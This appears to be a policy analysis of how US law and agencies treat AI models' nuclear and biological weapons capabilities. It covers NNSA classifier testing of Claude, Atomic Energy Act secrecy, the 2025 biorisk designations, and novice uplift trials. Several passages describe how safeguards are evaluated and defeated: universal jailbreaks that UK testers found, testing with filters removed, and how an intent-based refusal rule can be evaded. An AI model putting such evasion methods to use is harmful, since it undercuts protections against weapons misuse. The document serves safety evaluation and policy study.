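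When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, it produced some false alarms. During events in the Middle East that drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is a reasonable test of whether the classifier works in real use, but a fairly easy one, because a real spy would try to sound innocent.

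The company offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and suggested that the partnership could be a model for other national security fields. The case for such a partnership would be weaker in biology, because a company can hire experts who know the relevant science and are free to discuss it.

### Can a model leak what it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The same objection applies to the red-teaming, since a model without access to a secret would pass a test for leaking it whether or not its safeguards work.

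Her premise is probably right. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of Claude 4's training data: public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. "Non-public data from third parties" is vague, but nothing in the description suggests classified documents.

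Howard Morland worked out how the hydrogen bomb works without a security clearance, and a model might do the same from public physics. It would take experiments to find out whether Claude can, and NNSA, unlike the public, is in a position to know the answer.

Anthropic justifies the classifier mostly by pointing to future models. In its announcement, the company argued that as models become more capable, it has to monitor whether they can give users dangerous technical knowledge. On that view, the classifier is a worthwhile precaution even if current Claude models contain no secret information. The classifier also examines users' messages, so it could identify someone trying to build a weapon even if Claude's answers are useless to them.

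Khlaaf's objection limits what the 96% figure can prove, because the figure measures how often the classifier agreed with the intended labels. It would be just as high if Claude knew no nuclear physics, so it is not evidence that Claude was dangerous before or is safe now.

### Could the weights themselves be born secret?

Zhang and Henderson suggest that a model might be born secret, but their reasoning differs for open and closed models. If the public can retrieve nuclear information from an open-weight model, they argue, all the weights, or perhaps only those that hold the information, might be secret from the moment it was encoded. If the developer keeps the weights private and can filter the model's outputs, perhaps only the outputs are secret.

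The distinction makes practical sense because nobody can recall a published file, but it is less convincing as a reading of the Act. Whether something is Restricted Data depends on what the information is about, so locking a bomb design in a safe doesn't change its status. If a closed model's weights do contain such a design, a filter between the model and its customers reduces the chance that the company will communicate it, but the company still has the design on its servers, and someone could steal the weights without the filter.

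A better distinction is between a model that stores a secret and one that can work it out. A physicist's drawings of a bomb would be Restricted Data, but a physicist who could design one is not. If a model derives the design only when someone asks, it seems more natural to say that the secret comes into existence with the answer, whether the weights are open or closed. In practice the two kinds of model are hard to tell apart, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights like a document. Zhang and Henderson add that AI systems that do scientific research on their own might reconstruct secrets, and they want the government to test such systems as well as open-weight models.

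#### What the developer has to know

The Act's criminal penalties apply to someone who communicates Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or “with reason to believe” that somebody will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson think this requirement gives little protection to a developer who publishes a model without knowing what is in it. On their reading, Judge Warren assumed the *Progressive* editors had reason to believe this once he had found the information potentially harmful. They add that developers have warned about such risks themselves. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic wrote that it believed frontier models were substantially closer to posing real risks in fields that include nuclear weapons.

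This is a lot to infer from either piece of evidence. Warren was deciding whether to stop a publication, and officials had already warned the editors about it. Sending someone to prison would require much stronger proof. A general warning about frontier models is also far from knowledge that a particular model contains a particular secret. A developer would come much closer to that knowledge if NNSA tested the model and reported a leak. A company that wants to avoid liability might therefore prefer not to request a test, which is a good reason for the government to offer clear guidance, as Zhang and Henderson recommend.

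The knowledge requirement protects people from punishment, but it doesn't make the information less secret. The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is “about to” violate the Act. If the secretary of energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspects that a model is disclosing nuclear secrets, they can subpoena its developer in order to examine the model's outputs.

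#### Information that is already public

Most of a model's information about nuclear weapons comes from public sources. Zhang and Henderson seem too confident in seeing a "high chance" of liability if a model combines public facts into restricted information. They rely on the *Progressive* ruling, which does not bind other judges, whereas the Department of Energy's own reviewers have to consider how widely known a fact is. Liability is more likely when a model assembles something new than when it repeats an encyclopedia, which should carry little risk.

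#### No known enforcement

Zhang and Henderson cite no subpoena, injunction or prosecution against an AI developer under the Act. A formal decision to classify information in a privately trained model should leave a record in the Federal Register, but informal pressure would not. Zhang and Henderson mention “backchannel conversations” between the government and a handful of large laboratories, but doubt that this can work once many smaller developers reach the same point.

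Zhang and Henderson question the whole approach, writing that if an ordinary person can use a model to reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps concentrate less on restricting information and more on later steps towards a weapon. By contrast, the legal paper *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats the Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research, though it holds that the authority must come from Congress. No such authority exists for biology, so nobody could apply Zhang and Henderson's argument to a pathogen, even if they are right about nuclear secrets.

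### The 2024 memorandum and its plans for biology

On 24 October 2024, six months after the nuclear tests began, President Biden gave them a formal mandate. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25) divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. The Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, the forerunner of CAISI, would lead voluntary unclassified tests before release, including tests for biological and chemical risks. The Department of Energy would lead on nuclear risk and the National Security Agency on classified cyber tests.

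The nuclear instructions required the department, mainly through NNSA, to seek within 120 days the capability to test models quickly and systematically, with facilities for classified tests “using restricted data”. The department also had to prepare the technical and legal means to bring in government, proprietary and open-weight models. Within 180 days it had to complete a first evaluation of a frontier model, no more than 30 days after receiving the model, and where appropriate test fine-tuned versions as well as the original.

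Every year the department would also send the president a summary of its findings and recommend any corrective action, specifically including action needed to prevent unauthorised disclosure of Restricted Data under the Atomic Energy Act. Biden's officials had evidently considered that a model could reveal nuclear secrets, and planned to deal with this case by case.

Plans for chemical and biological weapons were at an earlier stage:

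| | Nuclear and radiological | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| Classified testing | Build the capability within 120 days | Write a roadmap for future tests within 210 days |
| First concrete step | Evaluate a frontier model within 180 days | Set up a pilot project with suitable facilities within 270 days |
| Report to the president | Yearly, with recommended corrective action | No separate report on classified tests |
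| Secrecy law | Restricted Data, and the executive order on classification | The executive order only |

The roadmap had to cover safeguards against other people mistaking a test for an attempt to develop weapons. Biden also asked the Department of Homeland Security to advise on whether proposed tests were feasible. The roadmap was due to the national security adviser in May 2025, the month Anthropic activated ASL-3. Biden did not require anyone to publish the roadmap.

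If agencies had carried out the plan, officials could have classified the biological findings without a new statute, because the government would have produced them. The plan did not tell officials to classify the companies' own results or models.

### What replaced it in June 2026

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026 (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). Section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) “rescinds and replaces” Biden's memorandum, NSM-25, and its associated guidance. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and blames it for ideological mandates and dangerous dependence on single vendors.

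The public text of NSPM-11 is mostly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. It contains no order to test models for nuclear, chemical or biological misuse. Trump asked for standard methods for testing AI for national security use, a test range, and partnerships with willing companies that may include joint red-teaming. These provisions are mainly about whether the government's systems are reliable and whether companies can protect their technology from theft. He had signed a separate order on 2 June that set up classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities.

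Classified nuclear or biological testing may still be going on. Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain unpublished testing instructions. NSPM-11 does not change agencies' existing legal powers, and NNSA had been testing Claude for six months before Biden directed any agency to do so. The public commitment to testing is gone, along with its deadlines and yearly report to the president. The loss probably matters more for biology, because the classified programme there was still largely a plan.

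Anthropic's dispute with the administration may also have affected this testing. Early in 2026 Trump directed federal agencies to remove the company's tools within six months, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain* reports that a federal judge in California sided with Anthropic against the broader restrictions on 27 August, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's ban does not directly cover NNSA, which belongs to the Department of Energy. NSPM-11 also lets agencies exempt “test and evaluation arrangements” when they would otherwise cut off a contractor under its terms. Officials could therefore keep testing Claude for nuclear risk while refusing to use it for anything else, but it is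 unclear whether they have.

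## The 2025 designations by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI

Government staff kept their nuclear findings about Claude to themselves, but findings about biology came out in public. Between May and August 2025, four American companies described how capable their models were in biology:

| Developer and model | Date | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | The company could not rule out that the model gives significant help towards a weapon |
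| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | The company would treat the model as High capability, without definitive evidence that it was |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | The model might have reached an alert level that comes before Google's danger level |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Summer 2025 | The model's biological expertise often exceeded that of human experts |

### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

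Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the ASL-3 standard, which it had never used before. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* defines the trigger for this standard as the ability to “significantly assist” people with a basic scientific or technical education who are trying to get, make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic compares this help with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023. It assumes that they have money and up to a year, but start with no specialist knowledge.

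Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 met this definition. It wrote in its *System Card* (2025) that it “cannot clearly rule out ASL-3 risks” and applied the safeguards as a “precautionary, provisional action”. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that “We’re not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky”.

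This wording follows from Anthropic's policy, which requires the company to treat a model as having crossed the threshold unless it can make a convincing case that the model is well below it. Most of its tests are therefore what it calls rule-out evaluations, which can clear a model if it does badly. Tests that could establish that a model is dangerous are harder to run because they usually need human volunteers. One internal team writes up the results, another criticises the report, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide.

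The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. Outside testers found that it still did poorly in other key parts, though several reported that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time, stayed under the old standard.

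ASL-3 affected customers through filters, which Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as classifiers that check both user inputs and model outputs and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that reliably defeat all of a system's safeguards. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period, so the company put less priority on blocking single facts that anyone can look up. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the filters.

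Anthropic also tightened its protection of the model weights. *Activating ASL3 protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are such a large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out, which gives the company a chance to notice.

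These measures are a poor substitute for classification. Governments classify information largely to keep it from foreign intelligence services, and the ASL-3 security standard explicitly does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. The company reasons that such states would gain little from a model at this level. That may be right about biology, but an official who regarded the weights as a national secret would want much stronger protection.

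Anthropic said it might remove the safeguards if further tests cleared Opus 4. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in February 2026, the company judged that the standard had proved feasible.

### The acquisition trial

The most striking evidence about Opus 4 came from a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. When Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers that July, Anthropic was the only one it credited with a human uplift trial. The trial worked like this:

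1. Anthropic hired participants through two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, and put them in groups of eight to ten.
2. The participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. They worked only on paper.
3. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed, so that refusals would not hide what it could do.
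4. Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.
5. Anthropic divided each Claude group's average score by the control group's.

The control group scored 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%, an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. The uplift for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was 1.53 times under the same updated rubric.

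Anthropic had decided in advance that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 fell below the lower threshold, but the company considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. This was sensible, because the ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had scored 22%, three percentage points lower, the uplift would have been almost 2.9 times. That difference is well within the control score's reported margin of error of 13 percentage points.

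If a control group scores 25%, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would give only a fourfold uplift, so the trial could not have reached the upper line of five. Anthropic also set an alternative danger line of 0.8 in "raw uplift". If that means the difference between the two scores, it was out of reach as well, but if it means the assisted group's own score, it was attainable. On the main measure, then, the trial could clear a model or leave the question open, but it could not show that a model was dangerous.

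Within those limits, the trial is decent evidence that Opus 4 helps people without expertise write better plans. The 38-point gap is large, and the three models rank as expected if more capable models help more. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) also reports that people using the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer critical failures than the control group.

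Yet every participant, with or without Claude, had at least one critical failure. The participants were contractors working for two days, whereas the threshold is about determined people with up to a year. Anthropic calls the trial controlled but does not mention random assignment, which outside researchers used in later trials. With groups this small, a few unusually able people in one group could noticeably change the result. The model had no safeguards, so the result applies directly to someone who steals the weights or gets past the filters, and only indirectly to an ordinary customer.

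The biggest gap is between writing a plan and carrying it out in a laboratory. Anthropic calls text-based trials much weaker proxies for real attacks, which also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to put into words. In 2024 it ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people followed basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot showed no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many experts think. That is possible, but a pilot with eight people doing fairly basic tasks is too limited to establish it.

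### ChatGPT agent and the High level

Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its models to reach High capability in biology soon. The company said its safeguards would need to be close to perfect. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out long tasks. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted that this was the first launch OpenAI had treated as High capability in biology and chemistry.

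OpenAI's wording was at least as cautious as Anthropic's. Its threshold for High is a model that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and in the *ChatGPT Agent* system card the company wrote that it did “not have definitive evidence” of this. It argued that earlier models had already been “on the cusp” of High, and that although each new release looked like a minor step, a series of such steps could take a model past the threshold. This is a good reason for precaution, since a company that compared each model only with the last one might never classify one as High.

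On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average. When OpenAI tested it on repairing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Its advantage was in finding and combining sources. On ten very hard questions that SecureBio chose, which depended on searching the literature, the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

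OpenAI also had seven biosafety and biosecurity experts use an unguarded version for three to five hours each. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and researchers with laboratory experience. A beginner would still need practical skills and judgement, and some of the model's mistakes could waste months of even a semi-experienced person's work. Even so, the experts thought the real threat would come from a resourceful, persistent novice, the kind of person the High level concerns. OpenAI designed its safeguards to cover help to experts as well.

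The company then ran a study with novices. Contractors with backgrounds in science or engineering, but not biology, took two one-hour quizzes about creating biological agents, one with ordinary search tools and the other with ChatGPT agent. On questions about the first biological agent, the average score was 44.7% without the model and 50.5% with it. On questions about the second, it was 37.8% without the model and 36.9% with it.

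OpenAI tested whether the benefit was larger than 0.6 standard deviations, which it counted as a large effect, and got p-values of 0.95 and 0.99. The same data, tested in the opposite direction, are fairly strong evidence that the benefit was smaller than 0.6, though a modest benefit remains possible.

This is compatible with Anthropic's trial, which gave participants a model without safeguards to measure what it could do. OpenAI gave novices an early version of the public product, so it was mostly measuring whether its protections worked. OpenAI's hour-long quiz also left less room for a model to help than Anthropic's two days of planning.

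OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use biology, which includes work that could serve either a vaccine or a weapon. A fast classifier checks all traffic for biology content and sends any it finds to a slower reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. In tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 84% of dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set. If both rates held for the same material, the two stages together would catch about 80% of it. OpenAI therefore also relies on the model's own refusals and on banning accounts, and says it may report extreme cases to the police. It was building a programme to give vetted researchers a less restricted version.

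In Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), OpenAI safety researcher Keren Gu defended the company's decision to act without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised this decision as an example for other developers.

OpenAI used almost identical language for its next flagship in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5* applies the High label to the reasoning version of that model, again without definitive evidence. This made the label less informative to officials, because if every new flagship gets it, the label cannot show them which model to worry about.

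### Google's alert and xAI's disclosure

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes the company's Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes protective measures. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* adds an earlier “alert threshold”, which indicates that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

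Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main model of that generation, “did not reach any of the Critical Capability Levels”, according to a bilingual edition of Google's technical report, *gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025). Google released a more powerful version, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, at the start of August and reported in its model card that this version may have reached the alert threshold for the first level of uplift in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

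This claim is uncertain in two ways, because the model only may have reached the alert, and the alert means only that a later model may soon reach the danger level. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* described the result as crossing “a critical threshold in some risk areas”, which sounds much more definite. Google reserved its strongest version of Deep Think for a select group of mathematicians and researchers. The Decoder mentions this limit when discussing the model's performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so it was probably not a weapons safeguard.

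xAI's statement about Grok 4 was different again, because it concerned expertise. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, group it with the other three companies' disclosures and say that all of them reported biological expertise frequently exceeding that of human experts. They also think that frontier models had probably not yet acquired the critical skills for making weapons. Both things can be true. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* points out that models have rapidly approached perfect scores on most of the public multiple-choice tests, even though most of them were below human experts in early 2023. A model can do this well on a test and still be little use to a beginner with a pipette.

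xAI described its restrictions in more detail for a later model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) sets out a policy of declining requests that show “clear intent” to cause severe harm, with extra emphasis on weapons of mass destruction and hacking. The company found that putting this policy in the model's standing instructions greatly reduced harmful answers. A rule based on intent is easier on honest researchers than OpenAI's rule about dual-use detail. It is also easier for a patient attacker to get round, since he can leave his intent out of the question.

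### Doubt leads to opposite results in companies and in law

The difference between "reached" and "cannot rule out" matters for classification. Anthropic's policy calls for more safeguards when there is doubt about a model, whereas Obama's order keeps information unclassified when there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy. The order also requires an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would cause. The uncertainty that obliged Anthropic to add safeguards in May 2025 would therefore have given an official a reason not to classify the information.

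An official who wanted to classify the findings could still have argued that even a small chance of a pandemic met the order's standard, which requires only that disclosure “could reasonably be expected” to cause damage. But the companies' own statements would have made that argument harder. The companies had published the general finding and said they were not certain of it, and Anthropic was openly considering whether it could remove the safeguards.

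### What the government received

The US AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute both tested Opus 4 before its release for risks from weapons, hacking and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic also promised both institutes a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report. It withheld some of its thresholds and results from the public because it considers them too sensitive to publish.

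This gave the US government some of the legal stake that the executive order requires. The American institute's own test results were government work, and the institute would control its copy of Anthropic's report. The government had a larger part in the chemical findings, because Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied partly on analysis by the two institutes. An official with the right authority could have classified the American analysis without a dispute over ownership. The lack of a biological secrecy statute therefore only partly explains why the designations led to safeguards rather than classification, since officials already had the power to classify some of the evidence.

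The Opus 4 system card has many pages on biology but only one paragraph on the nuclear tests, whose results Anthropic does not publish.

OpenAI gave early versions of ChatGPT agent to the UK institute and the US institute, by then named CAISI, so that they could attack its safeguards using biological questions OpenAI supplied. The British testers also received information that OpenAI does not publish, including its policy text and the reasoning of its monitoring model. Over four rounds, the British testers found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions. OpenAI patched all seven and then published a summary. A foreign agency therefore had deep access to the biological safeguards of an American model, which would have been difficult to arrange if the American government had treated the subject as secret.

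OpenAI had another link with the government through Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* mentions joint work there on how AI might help in wet laboratories, where people handle real chemicals and organisms.

#### The promise to notify officials

Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised to notify “a relevant U.S. Government entity” if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2. The policy did not name an agency, set a deadline or specify what the notice would contain. Anthropic added in a footnote that if it withheld a model from public release, it would probably share the evaluation details with the government instead of publishing them, so the public would learn least about the most dangerous models even without any classification.

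It is slightly unclear whether Opus 4 triggered the promise. Anthropic had not determined that the model's abilities required ASL-3, but its policy is to treat a model as requiring ASL-3 when it cannot rule that out. The question had little practical importance because Anthropic announced the designation publicly and the American institute had already tested the model. The promise would matter much more for a model that a company used only internally.

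The same policy covers the possibility that a rival passes a threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own standards, but it would also invest heavily in persuading the US government to regulate. It did not mention secrecy in this context.

### Washington's response to early 2026

In June 2025, within weeks of the ASL-3 announcement, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new name fits the Trump administration's general preference for promoting AI better than it fits a response to a safety warning. Testing continued, and OpenAI was already describing CAISI as a partner in its June post on biology.

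The Defense Department announced contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in June and July 2025. The same four companies made biological disclosures, which is unsurprising because they were among the leading American developers. OpenAI, Google and xAI made their disclosures after the announcements, so those disclosures could not have prompted the contracts. The contracts are still relevant to classification because the government can classify work done under them, but they do not cover safety tests that a company runs for its own purposes.

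The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. In the biosecurity section, it promised stronger screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, in which suppliers check what a customer wants before making it. The plan also gave CAISI a central role in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks. Both are sensible responses to biological uplift. Screening is particularly useful because it works even if a model has already given someone dangerous advice, whether the model is open or closed.

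The plan appeared two months after Anthropic's designation and less than a week after OpenAI's. It covers all of AI policy, so it is very unlikely to have been written in response to ChatGPT agent. Anthropic's announcement could have influenced it, but Anthropic did not claim that it had when it welcomed the plan's biosecurity provisions in September.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* considered which models CAISI should evaluate. Some specialised biological models, trained on data such as DNA sequences, might pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems, though the centre thought very few currently do. The largest was Evo 2, with 40 billion parameters. Size is a poor guide to risk, since a small model trained on hazardous biological data could be more dangerous than a large chatbot. General-purpose models can also operate the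 specialised ones, so testing either kind alone could miss what they can do together.

#### Export controls on test results

Officials were planning more tests, but existing law made some of them risky to run. Bloomfield and colleagues explained in December 2025 that US export controls can cover the results of a biological evaluation even if it takes place entirely inside the United States. The Commerce Department controls proprietary information about producing certain pathogens and toxins, and the State Department has stricter rules for biological agents designed or modified for military use. Either set of rules may apply when a model produces such information in a test or when a tester writes it down.

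The difficulty comes from the "deemed export" rule. If an American in Manhattan shows controlled information to a Canadian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Many of the best biosecurity experts are foreign, and a licence to share such information with them can take a month or more, but companies try to finish their evaluations in weeks. A company can delay its release, leave foreigners out of the tests or take the legal risk.

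The problem is more serious in some cases than in others. The Commerce Department requires no licence for many exports of biological technology to the 43 members of the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological weapons. The State Department requires authorisation for almost any transfer of its controlled information, and its exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia exclude biological agents. Both departments exempt information that is already public, but a company's confidential test results would generally not qualify.

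Another rule forbids Americans anywhere from doing work they know may assist the development of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not apply to safety testing, but they want the government to say so. Their examples are hypothetical, so it is hard to tell how often these rules have stopped a test. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI raised the problem with the White House, listing export controls among the “regulatory roadblocks to safety testing” and asking for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests.

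These rules came closer to secrecy than the other measures of 2025. They let the government limit which foreigners could see an evaluation, even if no official had classified it and the government had no stake in the information. They were also poorly suited to the danger from terrorists, because a company could legally show hazardous results to any number of Americans but might need permission to show them to a British expert who could help fix the model. The rules applied to particular biological information, and by then officials had rescinded a separate 2025 rule on exporting model weights.

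Bloomfield and colleagues see some value in the controls, which give companies a reason to test their models because a developer may be responsible for an illegal export if its public model gives controlled information to a foreign user. They recommend narrow exceptions for approved evaluators, with security checks and records that the government can audit.

#### Testing agreements that allow for classified work

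CAISI's agreements with developers moved closer to actual classification. NIST, which houses CAISI, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated 5 May 2026. These agreements support testing in classified environments. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, and experts from other agencies could take part in the evaluations.

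NIST attributed the agreements' new terms to directives from the commerce secretary and to the AI Action Plan. It did not mention the 2025 designations or biological weapons, so any influence from the designations would have to be indirect. If CAISI tests a model's biological abilities in a classified environment, an official could classify the results.

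## Trials that measured whether AI models help novices

The companies themselves produced most of the evidence behind the 2025 designations, so officials had reason to ask whether outside researchers found the same thing. In February 2026, two teams published studies of what novices could do with AI models from mid-2025. In one study, novices worked on hard biology problems on a computer, and AI made them several times more accurate. In the other, novices worked in a laboratory for eight weeks, and those with AI completed the main tasks no more often than those without it.

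### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory study, the largest public trial of its kind. The non-profit Active Site ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from late June to late August 2025. It recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning their group.

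Participants then came in for up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions for reaching it. Participants had to work out which materials to request from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

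Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. AI companies benefit from a reassuring result, but the forum had no authority over the trial's design. The researchers also registered their main measure before the work began and their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group, which left little room to bias the result.

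### Why “no significant difference” does not mean “no effect”

Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that one or two people could have changed the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges. Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13, a success rate of 17%, for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. That is more than two and a half times the rate without AI, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit. The researchers estimated that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

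The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by about three-quarters or multiplying them by about two and a half. A claim of no effect would need a narrow interval close to one. This interval is decent evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold gain, but it is too wide to show whether there was a smaller one.

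The trial's other results suggest a modest benefit. People with AI were more likely to succeed at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. The researchers also tracked 22 steps across the last four tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task like these, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. If 20 in 100 novices could complete a task using the internet, about 28 could do it with AI, but the true number might be anywhere from 15 to 52.

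The figure of 1.4 is the best available estimate for the models of that summer, but it is less reliable than the main result. The researchers chose this analysis only after the trial, and the clearest gain was in growing cells, which more than half of the participants managed without AI.

### Wrong advice in the transcripts

The participants' conversations with the models suggest one reason why AI helped so little. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA-assembly task. Before starting at the bench, each participant had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. This part takes no manual skill, and the researchers expected the models to be good at it.

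In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 produced the correct DNA, which implied a success rate at the bench of 21%. Many of the 56, however, had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted according to what people used in their last attempt. Of the 60, 27 had the wrong pieces and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method, which left 29 with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41%.

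Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, gave a similar explanation in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. He said the models would often “rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong”. Of the five tasks, the AI group had the higher success rate in every task except DNA assembly.

The 41% success rate probably overstates how well the others would have done with good advice, since people who chose the right pieces may have been more careful in general. If all 60 had started with a sound plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have produced the correct DNA, twice as many as actually did. They would still have had to complete the other core tasks. Wrong advice very likely prevented some successes in the AI group, but it is impossible to tell how many.

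Officials need to know which explanation is right, because a better chatbot will not help novices much if they fail for lack of hands-on practice, but the problem could disappear with the next model if the chatbot is misleading them. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and that the 2025 models were much less reliable when a participant wrote a poor question.

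### The same generation of models on a computer

The computer-based study gave a much more alarming result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without AI, usually on a single coding task.

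Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper's summary gives 4.16 times, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but this is an odds ratio. It compares the number of right answers per wrong answer, so it is somewhat higher than the ratio of the accuracies.

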